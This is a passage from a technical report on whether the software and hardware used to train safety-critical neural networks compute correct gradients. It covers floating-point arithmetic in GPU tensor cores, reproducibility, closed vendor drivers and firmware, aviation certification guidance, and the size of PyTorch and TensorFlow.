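where h is the curvature of the loss, meaning how fast its slope changes with w. Moderate positive curvature shrinks the difference. Negative curvature makes it grow, as does curvature so strong that ηh is greater than 2. A difference that grew by 1% a step would be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 steps. A real network has curvature of many sizes in different directions, so some differences fade while others grow.

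Activation functions add to the problem because a tiny change can switch part of the network on or off. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) says that iterative training combined with nonlinear functions causes extreme sensitivity to single-bit changes. Such changes can also affect inference, but perhaps less, because errors do not build up over training steps.

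### Gradients at points with no derivative

A specification also has to define the correct gradient at points where a function has no derivative. ReLU, the activation function in the LeNet example, returns x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Its slope is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so it has no derivative at zero. Any value from 0 to 1 is a defensible choice, and PyTorch and TensorFlow both use 0. In a computer, an input can easily be exactly zero, for instance when part of an image is completely black or a very small number rounds to zero, although this would almost never happen if inputs were random real numbers.

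No choice works in every case. For all x,

ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

so the slope of the left-hand side should be 1 everywhere. A framework that applies the chain rule with 0 as the slope of ReLU at zero will get 0 there. If it used ½ instead, it would get the correct answer of 1. But ReLU(ReLU(x)) is the same function as ReLU(x), and with ½ the chain rule gives ¼ for one and ½ for the other. Two programs for the same function can therefore have different gradients, and neither need contain a bug.

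The specification should thus define the gradient for a particular graph, with a stated convention at each such point. Max pooling, which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values, needs a convention for ties. Anyone who tests the stack needs to know these conventions too. A common test moves an input by a small amount h in each direction and compares the framework's gradient with

(L(x + h) − L(x − h)) / 2h

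For ReLU at zero this gives ½. The test would report an error in PyTorch, which correctly follows its own convention and returns 0.

The correct gradient has to be the derivative of the real-number function, with rounding treated as an error in computing it. The derivative of the program that runs would not work, because rounding makes the program's output flat between tiny jumps. That derivative is zero almost everywhere, so a network trained with it would learn nothing.

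### Arithmetic that the vendors do not document

A team that wants to predict the exact bits of a matrix product also needs to know how the chip adds. *MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that no public document specifies this for the matrix units in modern GPUs, which do most of the arithmetic in training. Vendor secrecy affects other parts of the stack too, but outsiders can investigate the arithmetic by giving the chip carefully chosen numbers and studying the results.

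*Revealing Floating-Point Accumulation Orders in Software/Hardware Implementations* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes one tool of this sort, FPRev, which recovers the order in which software or hardware adds a list of numbers. FPRev sets one entry in the list to a huge number M, another to −M, and the rest to 1. Rounding wipes out any 1 that the system adds to M or −M before the two cancel, so the result is the number of ones that joined the sum afterwards. FPRev can work out the whole order by moving M and −M around the list.

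Tests with FPRev on PyTorch 2.3 showed that plain 32-bit sums used the same order of addition on three generations of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, the V100, A100 and H100, but matrix products did not. In 16-bit matrix products, the tensor cores added 5 numbers at once on the V100, 9 on the A100 and 17 on the H100.

MMA-Sim goes further and reproduces the results bit for bit. Its model of a tensor core computes the products exactly, lines up all the numbers with the largest one, cuts off everything beyond a fixed number of binary places, and adds the truncated numbers exactly. For 16-bit inputs, the tensor core keeps 23 places on the V100, 24 on the A100 and 25 on the H100. The same multiplication can therefore give different results on the three chips even if the software is identical.

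With this method of adding, raising one of the inputs can lower the sum, as Fasi and colleagues (2021) found in *Numerical behavior of NVIDIA tensor cores*. For example, suppose a V100 adds four products of 2⁻²⁴ each to a running total just below 1. The tensor core keeps all four products, and the result is slightly more than 1. If the total starts at exactly 1, the cut-off moves up by one binary place, so the tensor core drops all four products and the result is 1.

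#### Low precision in FP8 training

Some of this hidden arithmetic has affected real training runs. Developers increasingly use 8-bit numbers (FP8) for the multiplications and add the products at higher precision. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek said in its DeepSeek-V3 report that NVIDIA's Hopper chips, such as the H100, kept only about 14 bits when adding FP8 products. According to Xie and colleagues, this significantly degraded the accuracy of DeepSeek's model in training. Using MMA-Sim, they put the figure at 13 binary places and found the same limit in NVIDIA's Ada Lovelace chips.

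Suppose the running total on a Hopper chip is 1 and the chip adds 16,384 more products, each equal to 1/16,384. The correct total is 2. But the tensor core keeps only 13 binary places, so the smallest amount it can add to 1 is 1/8,192. It cuts each product to zero, and the total stays at 1. NVIDIA's later Blackwell chips keep 25 places and would get 2. DeepSeek worked around the problem on Hopper by adding up partial results in full 32-bit precision on the GPU's ordinary cores.

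AMD's CDNA2 chips replace extremely small 16-bit numbers with zero. Such numbers are common in gradients, and PyTorch's developers reported that 16-bit training may fail to converge as a result. They switched the backward pass to a different 16-bit format with a wider range but less precision.

The next generation, CDNA3, handles those small numbers properly but rounds some intermediate results downwards instead of to the nearest value. On one CDNA3 instruction,

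2048 × 2048 − 2048 × 2048 − 0.000001 = −0.25

The answer is 250,000 times too large. Yet it is within the tolerance for a sum, which scales with the size of the products and here allows an error of more than 1. This kind of tolerance is reasonable for most sums, but it offers little protection when large terms cancel and the small remainder matters. Rounding down also pushes errors in one direction, so they are less likely to average out over many steps.

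#### How far probing can go

To validate MMA-Sim, Xie and colleagues tested each instruction on more than a million sets of random inputs. The model matched the chips on every bit, apart from some codes that mark invalid results. Other groups have since done similar work:

- *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025) covers nine GPUs up to the B200.
- *Hawkeye* (2026) reproduced 100,000 random matrix products exactly on an ordinary CPU, with a view to letting outsiders check a computation.
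- *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (2026) models three successive AMD generations, each of which adds in a different way.
- *SFU-Sim* (2026) does the same for the NVIDIA instructions that approximate functions such as exponentials. NVIDIA publishes accuracy bounds for these functions, but a bound does not determine the bits.

The results are impressive, but they are inferred from samples. A single V100 dot product takes eight 16-bit numbers and one 32-bit number, which allows about 10⁴⁸ combinations, so a million tests could easily miss a rare exception. Xie and colleagues say that Valpey and colleagues (2025) found errors in some earlier studies. The vendor has also made no promises about the arithmetic and may change it in its next chip.

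A more basic limit is that a model built by probing describes what the chip does, not what it should do. If a team adopted MMA-Sim's model of Hopper as its specification, the total that sticks at 1 would count as correct, and the team would need a separate accuracy requirement to rule it out.

### Getting the same result twice

Repeatability is different from correctness. Xie, Zhang and Chen distinguish two kinds of unrepeatable computation. For the same task, a non-deterministic computation gives different results from run to run on the same system, while a non-reproducible one gives different results on different systems. Fixing the random seeds removes the variation from starting weights and data order, but not from floating-point arithmetic.

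Pham, Qian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems*, measured this second kind of variation. They repeated training runs with the same data, algorithm and network, and separated the effect of deliberate randomness from that of libraries such as TensorFlow and cuDNN. The libraries alone changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9%, and accuracy on a single class of images by up to 52.4%. Deliberate randomness can have far larger effects. *Improving the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Software* (2025) cites results for one model that ranged from 8.6% to 99.0%.

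*Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) ran large experiments across different chips, networks and data sets, and also found that overall accuracy hardly changed while accuracy on some parts of the data varied much more. Removing the variation created an overhead of up to 746% on one type of GPU. Both studies are old by the standards of this field, and their exact figures are a poor guide to current libraries. The pattern still matters for safety, as the example of the frosted signs shows.

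More recent work has found causes that the usual explanation missed. Thinking Machines Lab asked a language model, Qwen3-235B, the same question 1,000 times with random sampling switched off, and got 80 different answers. The kernels were deterministic, but the order in which they added numbers depended on how many requests the server was handling together. With new kernels that kept the same order for any batch size, all 1,000 answers matched. On a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the new kernels.

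That cause mainly affects services with many users, since a training program usually sets its own batch size. It can also matter in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own outputs. Developers often use one program to generate the outputs and another to compute the gradients, and the two round differently. In one of Thinking Machines Lab's experiments, training collapsed partway through unless the team corrected for the mismatch or made the two programs produce identical results, bit for bit.

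#### Deterministic modes

Most developers who want repeatable training use a deterministic mode. NVIDIA offers one in its TAO training toolkit from version 7.0.1. A set of flags replaces atomic additions and automatic kernel selection with fixed alternatives, which slows training somewhat. PyTorch has a similar setting, which stops the program with an error if an operation has no deterministic version.

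These modes may not give the same results on different hardware or software. NVIDIA defines reproducible training as identical results from the same seed, data and hardware, so its definition doesn't cover a change of GPU. Thinking Machines Lab warns that a matrix product that repeats exactly on one machine may give a different value under another version of PyTorch. *Same Seed, Different Top Prediction* (2026) reports that switching between TPUs, GPUs and CPUs can affect even a finished model, AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of proteins. Aircraft stay in service for decades, and a company that wanted to repeat a training run after ten years would probably have to keep the old GPUs and software.

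#### The same bits on different machines

Some researchers have tried to make results independent of hardware. RepDL, a library from Microsoft, replaces PyTorch's operations with versions that round every basic function correctly and add in a fixed order. Xie, Zhang and Chen argue that this need not be slow. A typical convolution layer in ResNet-50, an image network, requires 802,816 separate sums per image. An A100 GPU has 6,912 cores, so there are enough sums to keep every core busy even if each sum is computed from start to finish on a single core.

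They say that the analysis of the backward pass is similar, but the small LeNet layer is a counterexample. Its forward pass has 5,400 separate sums per image, or 345,600 for a batch of 64. The weight gradient has only 54 sums, of 57,600 products each, so using one core per sum would leave nearly all of the GPU's cores idle. RepDL also offers pairwise addition, which can use more cores while keeping the order fixed, so the problem is only speed.

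RepDL works only with 32-bit numbers, because its method depends on standard arithmetic that the matrix units do not provide for smaller formats. Microsoft's *RepDL* page describes it as a research project for "academic and non-production purposes", so in its current form it is an unlikely basis for a certification project.

RepOps, a similar library, has gone further in practice. *Verde* (2025) reported an overhead of about 200% for small matrix products and 300% for training a small language model on some machines. At that time, the library worked only with a single GPU on each side. By September 2026, the OPEN-1B developers had used it to train a model on many GPUs, and anyone can repeat any step of that training on an ordinary CPU, an NVIDIA GPU or an Apple GPU. The main matrix products ran several times slower in RepOps than in standard PyTorch. RepOps is also proprietary, so using it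 to make training repeatable adds another closed library to the stack.

Using integers is another way to get reproducible results, because integer addition gives the same total in any order as long as the numbers do not overflow. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports a language model that gives identical outputs on ARM and x86-64 processors. This result covers only running a trained model, however. Training depends on gradients that vary enormously in size, and floating-point numbers were designed to handle such a range.

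### A stack that repeats the same mistake

A repeatable stack can still compute the wrong result. Suppose the kernel for the weight gradients has an incorrect loop limit and always skips the last three of the 900 positions. It returns the same bits every time, so a hundred training runs would produce identical weights, and comparing them would not reveal the error. The Hopper total that sticks at 1 is a real example, since the hardware reliably repeats that wrong result.

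To find the fault, the team has to compare the kernel with something outside it, such as a plain program that computes the same gradient in 64-bit arithmetic. Whether the comparison catches the fault depends on the tolerance. Three positions out of 900 account for 0.33% of the products. If the products are all of similar size, the error stays within the 0.34% that the worst-case formula allows for adding 57,600 products one after another, and the faulty kernel passes. If the team knows that the kernel adds in pairs, it can use the tolerance of 0.0001%, which the error could exceed by a factor of more than 3,000. Knowing the order of addition is useful even to a team that does not need bit-identical results. Without that knowledge, the team could still set a tighter limit based on typical rounding errors, which tend to cancel, and accept an occasional false alarm.

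A stack can also meet the standard of correctness for a single operation without being reproducible. A stack with atomic additions, for example, may give different weights on every run while each gradient stays well within a sensible tolerance.

Repeatability makes errors easier to find. If a stack should always give the same bits, then any difference between two runs indicates a fault, whereas on a non-deterministic stack it could be ordinary rounding. Repeatability also helps engineers reproduce a failure and trace its cause. But matching results are weaker evidence of correctness the more the two runs have in common. Two runs on one machine share all of their design errors. OPEN-1B's checks on different brands of chip would expose many hardware problems, but they all use the same library, RepOps, so a wrong formula in it would give the same wrong bits on every chip. Agreement between two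 kernels that separate teams wrote from the same specification would be better evidence, provided the specification gives the right formula.

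## Closed drivers, firmware and vendor libraries

A reviewer with the source code would probably take only minutes to spot a loop that stops three positions early. If the loop is in a cuDNN kernel, nobody outside NVIDIA can read the source. A customer who notices that the gradient is wrong can report it and wait for a fix.

Cima and colleagues put proprietary drivers and the lack of transparency first among their reasons for concern. They do not spell out how secrecy leads to a lack of assurance, but the reasoning seems to go like this:

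1. Vendors withhold information that an outsider would need to understand some layers of the stack.
2. Without it, an outsider cannot establish what those layers compute.
3. Vendors do not supply evidence of their own instead.
4. A fault in those layers could change the weights without anyone noticing.

The first and fourth claims are true, but the second and third are too strong. If all four were true, a developer would need to test the finished model to have good grounds for trusting the weights.

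### What the vendors withhold in late 2026

| What an outsider might want | NVIDIA | AMD |
|---|---|---|
| Source code of the kernel libraries | Closed for cuBLAS and the core of cuDNN, open for CUTLASS and some cuDNN kernels | Open |
| Source code of the translator into chip instructions | Closed | Open |
| Manual for the chip's instructions | Little more than a list of names | Published |
| Source code of the user-space driver | Closed | Open |
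| Source code of the driver's operating-system kernel part | Open | Open |
| Source code of the firmware | Closed | Closed |
| List of hardware faults (errata) | Rarely available | Partly visible in the compiler's source code |

cuBLAS is NVIDIA's library for matrix products. Alongside it, NVIDIA publishes CUTLASS, a collection of source code templates from which a programmer can build matrix products and convolutions. In version 4.7, NVIDIA added an analysis of the execution schedules of certain kernels, which stops compilation when it finds a known concurrency problem. Recent additions to the open layer on top of cuDNN include weight-gradient kernels for the backward pass, according to NVIDIA's *Welcome to The cuDNN Blog*. A team that builds its own convolution with CUTLASS can review every line of it and do without cuDNN.

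NVIDIA's compiler turns the team's code into PTX, a documented intermediate code. A closed program called ptxas, or the driver itself, then turns PTX into the chip's own instructions, and the team cannot review how it does so. For example, the PTX instruction `fma.rn.f32` multiplies two numbers, adds a third and rounds once. Using NVIDIA's disassembler, the team can see that this became an instruction called `FFMA`. That looks right, but NVIDIA publishes only a one-line description of `FFMA`. Tom's Hardware reported that the CUDA licence forbids reverse engineering such output to run it on other makes of chip, but the ban does not seem to cover a team that only checks its own kernels.

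The team would also need the timing rules, which NVIDIA does not publish. Jia and colleagues took apart the machine code of NVIDIA's Volta chips in 2018 and found that each instruction specifies how many cycles to wait before the next one. The translator has to set this number correctly, because for many instructions the chip does not check whether an earlier result is ready. If the number were too low, a multiplication could use an old value without any error message. Open alternatives to the translator are at an early stage. According to Phoronix's *Open-Source NVIDIA NVK Vulkan Driver Now Supports DLSS*, NVIDIA's closed graphics driver can translate PTX, but its open counterpart, NVK, cannot yet.

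#### The firmware under the open driver

NVIDIA's open driver modules contain only part of the driver. Since the Turing generation of 2018, NVIDIA's GPUs have included a small processor, the GPU System Processor (GSP). According to NVIDIA's *Chapter 44. GSP Firmware*, the GSP initialises and manages the GPU, including tasks that the driver traditionally performed on the CPU. Phoronix's *NVIDIA Pushes 62MB Of GSP Binary Firmware Blobs Into Linux-Firmware.Git* explains that the driver is now split between the CPU and the GSP, and that the GSP part comes only as binary firmware. The files for three generations of chips took up 62 MB, compared with 80 MB for all of AMD's GPU firmware from about a decade.

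Customers with Turing to Hopper chips can still install the closed modules and switch the GSP firmware off, but on Blackwell NVIDIA requires the open modules, which depend on the firmware. All parts of the driver must also come from the same release, as NVIDIA explained when it first published the open modules, so a team that has reviewed one version of the open code cannot keep it while upgrading the closed part.

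Two newer drivers will not change this much. Engineers from NVIDIA and Red Hat are writing Nova, a driver inside Linux itself that is meant to eventually replace NVIDIA's open modules. Krummrich and Hubbard presented it in Prague in October (*Nova*, 2026). It had about 10,000 lines in a test version of Linux 6.19, according to slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference, so one person could still read it. IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA vuole cambiare completamente i driver Linux* reports that Nova can start the GSP firmware on chips from Turing to Blackwell, but that support for running CUDA programs is still only planned.

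The other driver, nvdriver, is an unofficial replacement for NVIDIA's main kernel module, and its developers used AI to help reverse-engineer the original. Linuxiac's *Unofficial NVIDIA Linux Kernel Driver Emerges with CUDA Support* reports that nvdriver supports PyTorch and cuDNN. Users still have to get the firmware and the user-space driver from NVIDIA, according to Tom's Hardware's *New open-source Linux Nvidia GPU driver unlocks hidden performance and features*. Nvdriver can also run a V100's memory 26% faster than NVIDIA intended, which would concern a certifier.

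#### Manuals and lists of faults

NVIDIA publishes some hardware documentation for volunteers who write open drivers. In the forum thread *Clarifying 560 series drivers' open sourced'ness vs kernel-module-type=proprietary*, someone replying on NVIDIA's behalf calls this help "pretty modest" and recommends the closed user-space driver for production. NVIDIA's library release notes list known and fixed problems, including some that involve wrong results. The company has no comparable public list for its chips.

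AMD hides less because its translator is part of LLVM, an open-source compiler. The source code reveals some hardware faults that programmers had to name and work around, including one that affects misaligned access to memory shared by a group of cores.

Google's TPUs are more closed than either. XLA, the compiler that turns a network into a TPU program, is largely open source. But the software that generates the final instructions and controls the chip comes as a binary, libtpu, and Google does not publish a manual for those instructions.

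### Why Daedalean chose FPGAs for its aircraft computer

Daedalean has described what happens when a small company asks GPU vendors for this kind of information. Its onboard computer needed 2 to 5 trillion 8-bit operations per second for each camera, so it seemed to need a GPU or something equally powerful. The company preferred field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs), chips whose circuits the customer configures, and explains why in Appendix B of the report by Cima and colleagues. The appendix was omitted from the first edition for confidentiality, and Daedalean made it public only in January 2024.

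Appendix B, on GPUs in flight, discusses two documents from Europe's EASA that describe acceptable means of compliance (AMC), which an applicant may follow or replace with an equivalent. *AMC 20-152A Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware (AEH)* (2020) covers electronic hardware at Levels A to C. *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) covers processors with several active cores at the same levels. The American counterparts are the FAA's *AC 20-152A* (2022) and *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024).

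AMC 20-152A treats graphics processing as a sign that a device is complex, so a GPU has to meet the AMC's objectives for complex COTS devices. Only some of these objectives apply at Level C.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | What Daedalean reported |
|---|---|---|
| COTS-2 | Manage the choice of device, with access to its manual, datasheet and errata, and at Levels A and B consider its maturity | Vendors replace designs within a few years, treat manuals and datasheets as trade secrets, and often fix faults silently or not at all |
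| COTS-3 | Establish reliability if the device will operate outside the manufacturer's limits | Extreme temperatures may upset clocks and signals, and chips sold as the same product may differ in timing |
| COTS-4 | Propose a means of compliance for microcode that the manufacturer has not qualified | An AMD Polaris 11 chip loads about 650 KB of secret binary microcode, which controls power management and scheduling, among other things |
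| COTS-5 | Assess the errata that matter for the intended use | Vendors of high-end GPUs rarely make errata available |
| COTS-7 | Define and verify the use of the device, including its interface with software | No vendor of a powerful enough device would provide sufficient information |

Daedalean signed the vendors' legal agreements and still did not learn enough. It also reverse-engineered one open-source driver and adapted part of it, but got stuck for lack of information. The company guessed that vendors leave some functions undocumented to avoid patent lawsuits, and that aviation buys too few chips to change their behavior. This is one company's experience up to 2021. But Daedalean had a strong commercial reason to make a GPU work, so its failure to get the documents is fairly good evidence that a small customer can't get them.

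The appendix is less negative about the guidance on multi-core processors. Daedalean used a draft of AMC 20-193, which assumes that software stays on the same core after start-up. A GPU instead assigns thousands of threads to whichever cores are free. Daedalean thought an applicant could still make a case, because the threads all run the same program on different data, and an application normally needs only a few such programs. An engineer could measure each one and build a good model of its timing.

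The other objectives looked harder. One planning objective requires the applicant to say whether the platform keeps programs' memory and processing time separate, and to name the tools for verifying the software. Cores in the same group share caches, so they do not count as separate. Daedalean found few suitable tools and called the effort "on the edge of prohibitive". The applicant must also document the processor's settings and deal with ways programs could slow each other down. Working settings are fairly easy to find but may be impossible to document. A GPU can also take over the connection to the CPU's main memory, and controlling that might require extra hardware.

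The final version of AMC 20-193 has an exception for graphics processors that are controlled by another core and linked to it only by conventional data buses. The exception might apply between a CPU and a GPU on its own card. It probably would not apply among the cores inside the GPU, because they share memory.

### Which objections apply to training

Neither document applies to a GPU that stays on the ground. A GPU driver in an aircraft is airborne software, and DO-178C applies to it in full, even in the Level D method of Dmitriev and colleagues. A driver in a data centre does not have to meet DO-178C.

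Several of the practical problems also disappear in training, because a data centre keeps its GPUs within the manufacturer's temperature limits and a late result does no harm. Some chips may detect small failures and repeat the operation. Daedalean dislikes this feature because it makes timing unpredictable in flight, but in training it prevents a wrong result and causes only a brief delay.

The lack of errata is just as serious in training. Suppose a chip computes some products incorrectly when an image's width is not a multiple of eight, and the vendor works around the fault in its next driver without disclosing it. A team that trained a runway-sign detector with the old driver would not know to recheck it.

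Microcode matters less in training than in flight, but it can still affect calculations. Slow power management is harmless, but setting the voltage too low could corrupt a calculation. The scheduler can affect the order of additions in kernels that use atomic operations.

Daedalean's point about automatic kernel selection also applies to training. Frameworks can generate competing versions of a convolution from a template, and a person probably couldn't review the generated code. Daedalean notes that developers could choose the versions in advance for one hardware configuration and a limited set of data layouts. A training team could do the same and then test only the versions it chose.

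In AMC 20-152A's guidance on hardware design tools, EASA says that an applicant need not formally assess a tool's problem reports if the applicant has completely and independently assessed the tool's output. If certifiers applied the same principle to training, secrecy about errata would matter only to the extent that tests of the model were incomplete. Tests of a network that reads camera images are always incomplete, so secrecy would still matter for these networks.

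### What outsiders can learn without the source code

Outsiders can sometimes establish what closed layers compute. Researchers have reproduced the secret arithmetic of NVIDIA's matrix units bit for bit by probing the chips. A training team has an easier task, because it only needs to check the operations its network uses. The LeNet layer has one filter size, one image size and one batch size. The team can run the closed kernel on thousands of batches and compare every gradient with the one computed by a program whose code it can read.

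Source code is still valuable because it shows which cases to test. Suppose a kernel switches to a different method when free memory falls below some limit, and that method contains a mistake. A reviewer would see the branch in the code, but a tester without the code might never trigger it. Test results for one version of a closed library are also weak evidence about the next, because the tester doesn't know what the vendor changed.

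EASA can accept undisclosed designs even in airborne equipment. AMC 20-152A acknowledges that users of COTS devices usually cannot get the design data, and sets objectives they can meet without it. For example, EASA accepts microcode as part of a device if the manufacturer supplies it, controls its versions and qualifies it together with the chip, so the applicant does not need to see the source code. Daedalean had trouble because it lacked both the source code and most of the substitutes for it.

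### Would open source be enough?

Reviewing the source code would also not be enough if vendors published all of it, because the chip runs binaries that may not match it. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* that a binary can contain a backdoor that is absent from its source code.

In Thompson's example, an attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source code could find this change, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler insert both changes whenever it compiles a new copy of itself. The attacker builds this compiler once and then deletes both changes from its source code, but the binary still passes them on to every compiler that people build with it. An attacker could target the code that computes a convolution's weight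 gradient in the same way. Thompson warned that such tampering gets harder to find in lower layers, down to microcode.

Certifiers of training tools have more reason to worry about accidents than sabotage, and an accidental bug would rarely copy itself like this. But an ordinary compiler bug can also turn correct source code into an incorrect binary, and nobody can find that bug by reading the kernel's source.

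David A. Wheeler devised a defence called diverse double-compiling, which he published in 2005 and extended in his 2009 dissertation. To check a suspect compiler that was built from its own source code, an engineer does the following:

1. Compile the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler. The result has different bits from the suspect, but should behave as the source code prescribes.
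2. Use this new compiler to compile the same source code again.
3. Compare the output with the suspect binary. If the suspect matches its source code, the two should be identical.

The compiler must always produce the same output from the same input. The second compiler can be slow or old, but it must not contain the same attack. Wheeler used the method on GCC, a large compiler in everyday use.

A company with AMD hardware could apply this method to LLVM, using GCC as the second compiler. A company with NVIDIA hardware cannot apply it to ptxas, because the company does not have the source code. This advantage of open source is real but limited. The method shows only that a binary matches its source, so it would not detect a mistake in the source itself, such as the loop that stops three positions early. It also does not cover the firmware or the chip.

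Even the open parts of NVIDIA's stack come with no such assurance by default. NVIDIA's installer includes the open driver modules precompiled for convenience. Users who want to be sure they are running the published code have to build the modules themselves from exactly the matching version.

### Evidence from the vendor

A vendor can let an assessor examine its software without showing it to customers. NVIDIA has done this with its automotive software. In January 2025 it announced that version 6.0 of DriveOS, the operating system for its in-car computers, would conform to ISO 26262 at ASIL D once the German testing company TÜV SÜD released the certificate. By March it was describing DriveOS as safety-certified. TÜV SÜD had also certified NVIDIA's automotive engineering processes for cybersecurity, but that certification does not cover any particular product.

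These are the vendor's own announcements, so a carmaker should ask for the certificate and the assessor's report, which would give the exact version, hardware and conditions of use. Still, DriveOS includes software for running networks on a GPU. If an assessor has examined that software at ASIL D, closed GPU code can pass a strict assessment when the vendor cooperates.

This evidence does not cover training. DriveOS runs in the car, while developers train networks on data-centre GPUs with the ordinary CUDA toolkit and driver. NVIDIA's *End User License Agreement* (2026) covers the toolkit and driver but does not list DriveOS among its products. DriveOS may share code with the toolkit and driver, but a certificate for one build on one chip does not extend to another build on a different chip.

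In March 2025 NVIDIA launched Halos, a broader safety programme that it describes as reaching from the cloud to the car. Halos includes a laboratory that inspects the products of carmakers and their suppliers. ANAB, an American accreditation body, has accredited the laboratory as competent to carry out inspections, but this does not mean that anyone has checked the gradients in cuDNN.

Vendors supply evidence when enough customers need it, but apparently not yet for training. Daedalean saw no economic incentive for GPU vendors to change in the near future, because the aviation market was still very small. The car industry is a much bigger customer, but carmakers that trust their tests can leave training tools unqualified under ISO 26262, so they have little reason to demand more evidence.

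NVIDIA could make its software easier to assure without publishing source code. It could promise a maximum error for each kernel, support one version for many years, and tell registered customers about every fault that can produce a wrong number. The last would probably take the least work, since the company must already track such faults to fix them.

### Smaller stacks and custom hardware

A company could also avoid most of the closed layers, most simply by training on CPUs. Intel and AMD publish instruction manuals and lists of known faults for their CPUs, and Cima and colleagues say that some CPUs come with certification evidence under AMC 20-152A. The training software can also be small. Andrej Karpathy's llm.c includes a program of about 1,000 lines of C that trains the language model GPT-2 on a CPU without PyTorch. CPUs still contain closed microcode, so this stack is not completely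 open.

The main drawback of training on a CPU is that it is slower than a GPU. Cima and colleagues estimate that a network that processes six 12-megapixel images a second needs on the order of 10 trillion operations per second, or about 1.7 trillion per image. The backward pass typically takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training needs roughly 5 trillion per image. If a team trained on a million full-size images, ten times each, a GPU that sustains 300 trillion operations per second would finish in about two days, while a CPU that sustains 1 trillion would take about 19 months. A CPU would be adequate for a network as small as LeNet.

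A small framework on an open GPU stack is a compromise. Tinygrad, for example, is much smaller than PyTorch and can control some AMD GPUs without ROCm. It still has to load AMD's firmware, and a small project has fewer users to find its bugs.

FPGAs give a company more control, which is why Daedalean preferred them for flight. Engineers describe the circuits in a language such as Verilog, and software tools turn the description into a configuration for the chip. At Levels A and B, EASA expects the applicant to review this design and trace it to the requirements. Vendors also sell ready-made blocks, but they deliver some as finished hardware with no readable design. The design tools are usually proprietary as well, so the applicant has to check their output by simulation and testing the chip.

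The company would also have to design an instruction set for its circuits, write a compiler that translates networks into it, and verify both. Custom-made chips can be more efficient than FPGAs, but they cost more up front. Daedalean's circuits only needed to run the forward pass, but training also requires the backward pass and usually more precise arithmetic. Even if a device with Daedalean's 5 trillion operations per second could train at full speed, the example run would take almost four months.

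A team that trains on GPUs can still use a slow, readable stack on a CPU to check selected steps by recomputing them. In the example above, the CPU would take about five minutes to recompute a step with a batch of 64 images, so the team could check a thousand steps in under four days.

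## Size and defects of TensorFlow and PyTorch

Cima and colleagues gave complexity as their second reason for doubting what the training stack computes, using TensorFlow as their example. TensorFlow's source code is open, as is PyTorch's, but it is hard to read enough of it to know what it will compute on a particular machine.

### How much there is to review

In 2021 TensorFlow had more C++ files than the small operating-system kernel seL4 had lines of C. seL4, which researchers proved correct in 2009, is about 8,700 lines long.

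Size alone does not rule out certification. By a widely quoted estimate, the Boeing 787 needs about 6.5 million lines of code. If TensorFlow's C++ and Python files averaged 200 lines, the framework had about 2.5 million lines. But aircraft suppliers write requirements before code, and they divide the code among separate systems with their own assurance levels. A certifier would recognise little of the TensorFlow and PyTorch documentation as requirements.

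File counts also don't show how many routes a calculation can take through the code. Simon (2025), in *the bug that taught me more about PyTorch*, explains that PyTorch has separate implementations of the same operation for different devices, and chooses among them based on the device, the number format and the shape of the data. The arrangement of the numbers in memory can also affect the choice. An operation that supports three number formats, three kinds of device and two memory layouts, and can run with or without PyTorch's compiler, would have 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 routes. When PyTorch 2.0 came out in 2023, its developers counted more than 2,000 operations, including variants. At 36 routes each, that would give over 70,000 routes. This figure is crude because many routes share code and some don't exist, but two users who call the same function may still run quite different code.

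The code also changes quickly. Argonne National Laboratory (2026) keeps its own version of torchtitan, a PyTorch library for training large models, and merged changes from the original 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, the laboratory runs 50 training steps in a deterministic mode and checks that the loss, the size of the gradients and the peak memory use match the previous results exactly. If they don't, engineers look for the change responsible. PyTorch went from version 2.0 to 2.7 between March 2023 and April 2025, or about one release every three and a half months. At that rate, there would be a dozen or more releases during a four-year certification project.

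A team that freezes one version of TensorFlow or PyTorch keeps that version's bugs, including those the developers fix later. Someone therefore has to read the notes for every new release and work out which of the fixed bugs affect the frozen version.

### Relying on a small part of the framework

Most projects use only a fraction of a framework, so its total size may not matter. For example, the LeNet variant that Cima and colleagues print has 11 layers but only six kinds of operation. When all the images are the same size, training repeats the same few dozen calculations millions of times.

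A team could make this argument precise by logging every operation in the run, along with its device, number format, array sizes and memory layout. A list of function names would not be enough, because one function can call many kernels. The team would then test every entry in the log and check that nothing else ran. This approach addresses the complexity problem well for small networks.

The log has to cover the whole run because the framework might use a different kernel for the last batch if it is smaller than the others. MNIST, for example, has 60,000 training images, which in batches of 64 makes 937 full batches and a last one of 32. A log of only the first hundred steps would not include that last batch.

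Testing each entry separately also assumes that earlier calculations do not affect later ones, and PyTorch's compiler can break that assumption. The compiler, `torch.compile`, turns a model into a graph, merges operations and generates faster code, which it stores for reuse. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that should return 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, one number per call. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, so a test that called it only once would have passed. The error occurred because the compiler reused old code after a counter had changed.

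The runway-sign team could avoid many of these problems by switching the compiler off, training on one GPU, dropping the last partial batch and freezing all the software in one image. Training would be slower, but that is probably acceptable for a small detector. A company that trains a large language model on hundreds of GPUs could not do the same.

### Why the loss can fall with a wrong gradient

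A silent error is a wrong result with no crash, warning or error message. In many programs, people notice wrong results anyway, as when a customer sees a wrong bank balance. In training, nobody knows what the weights should be, so developers mostly watch the loss, which can fall even when the gradient is wrong.

Let g be the correct gradient, with one entry per weight, and g′ the gradient that the stack actually uses. For a small step size η, one update changes the loss by about

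−η (g · g′)

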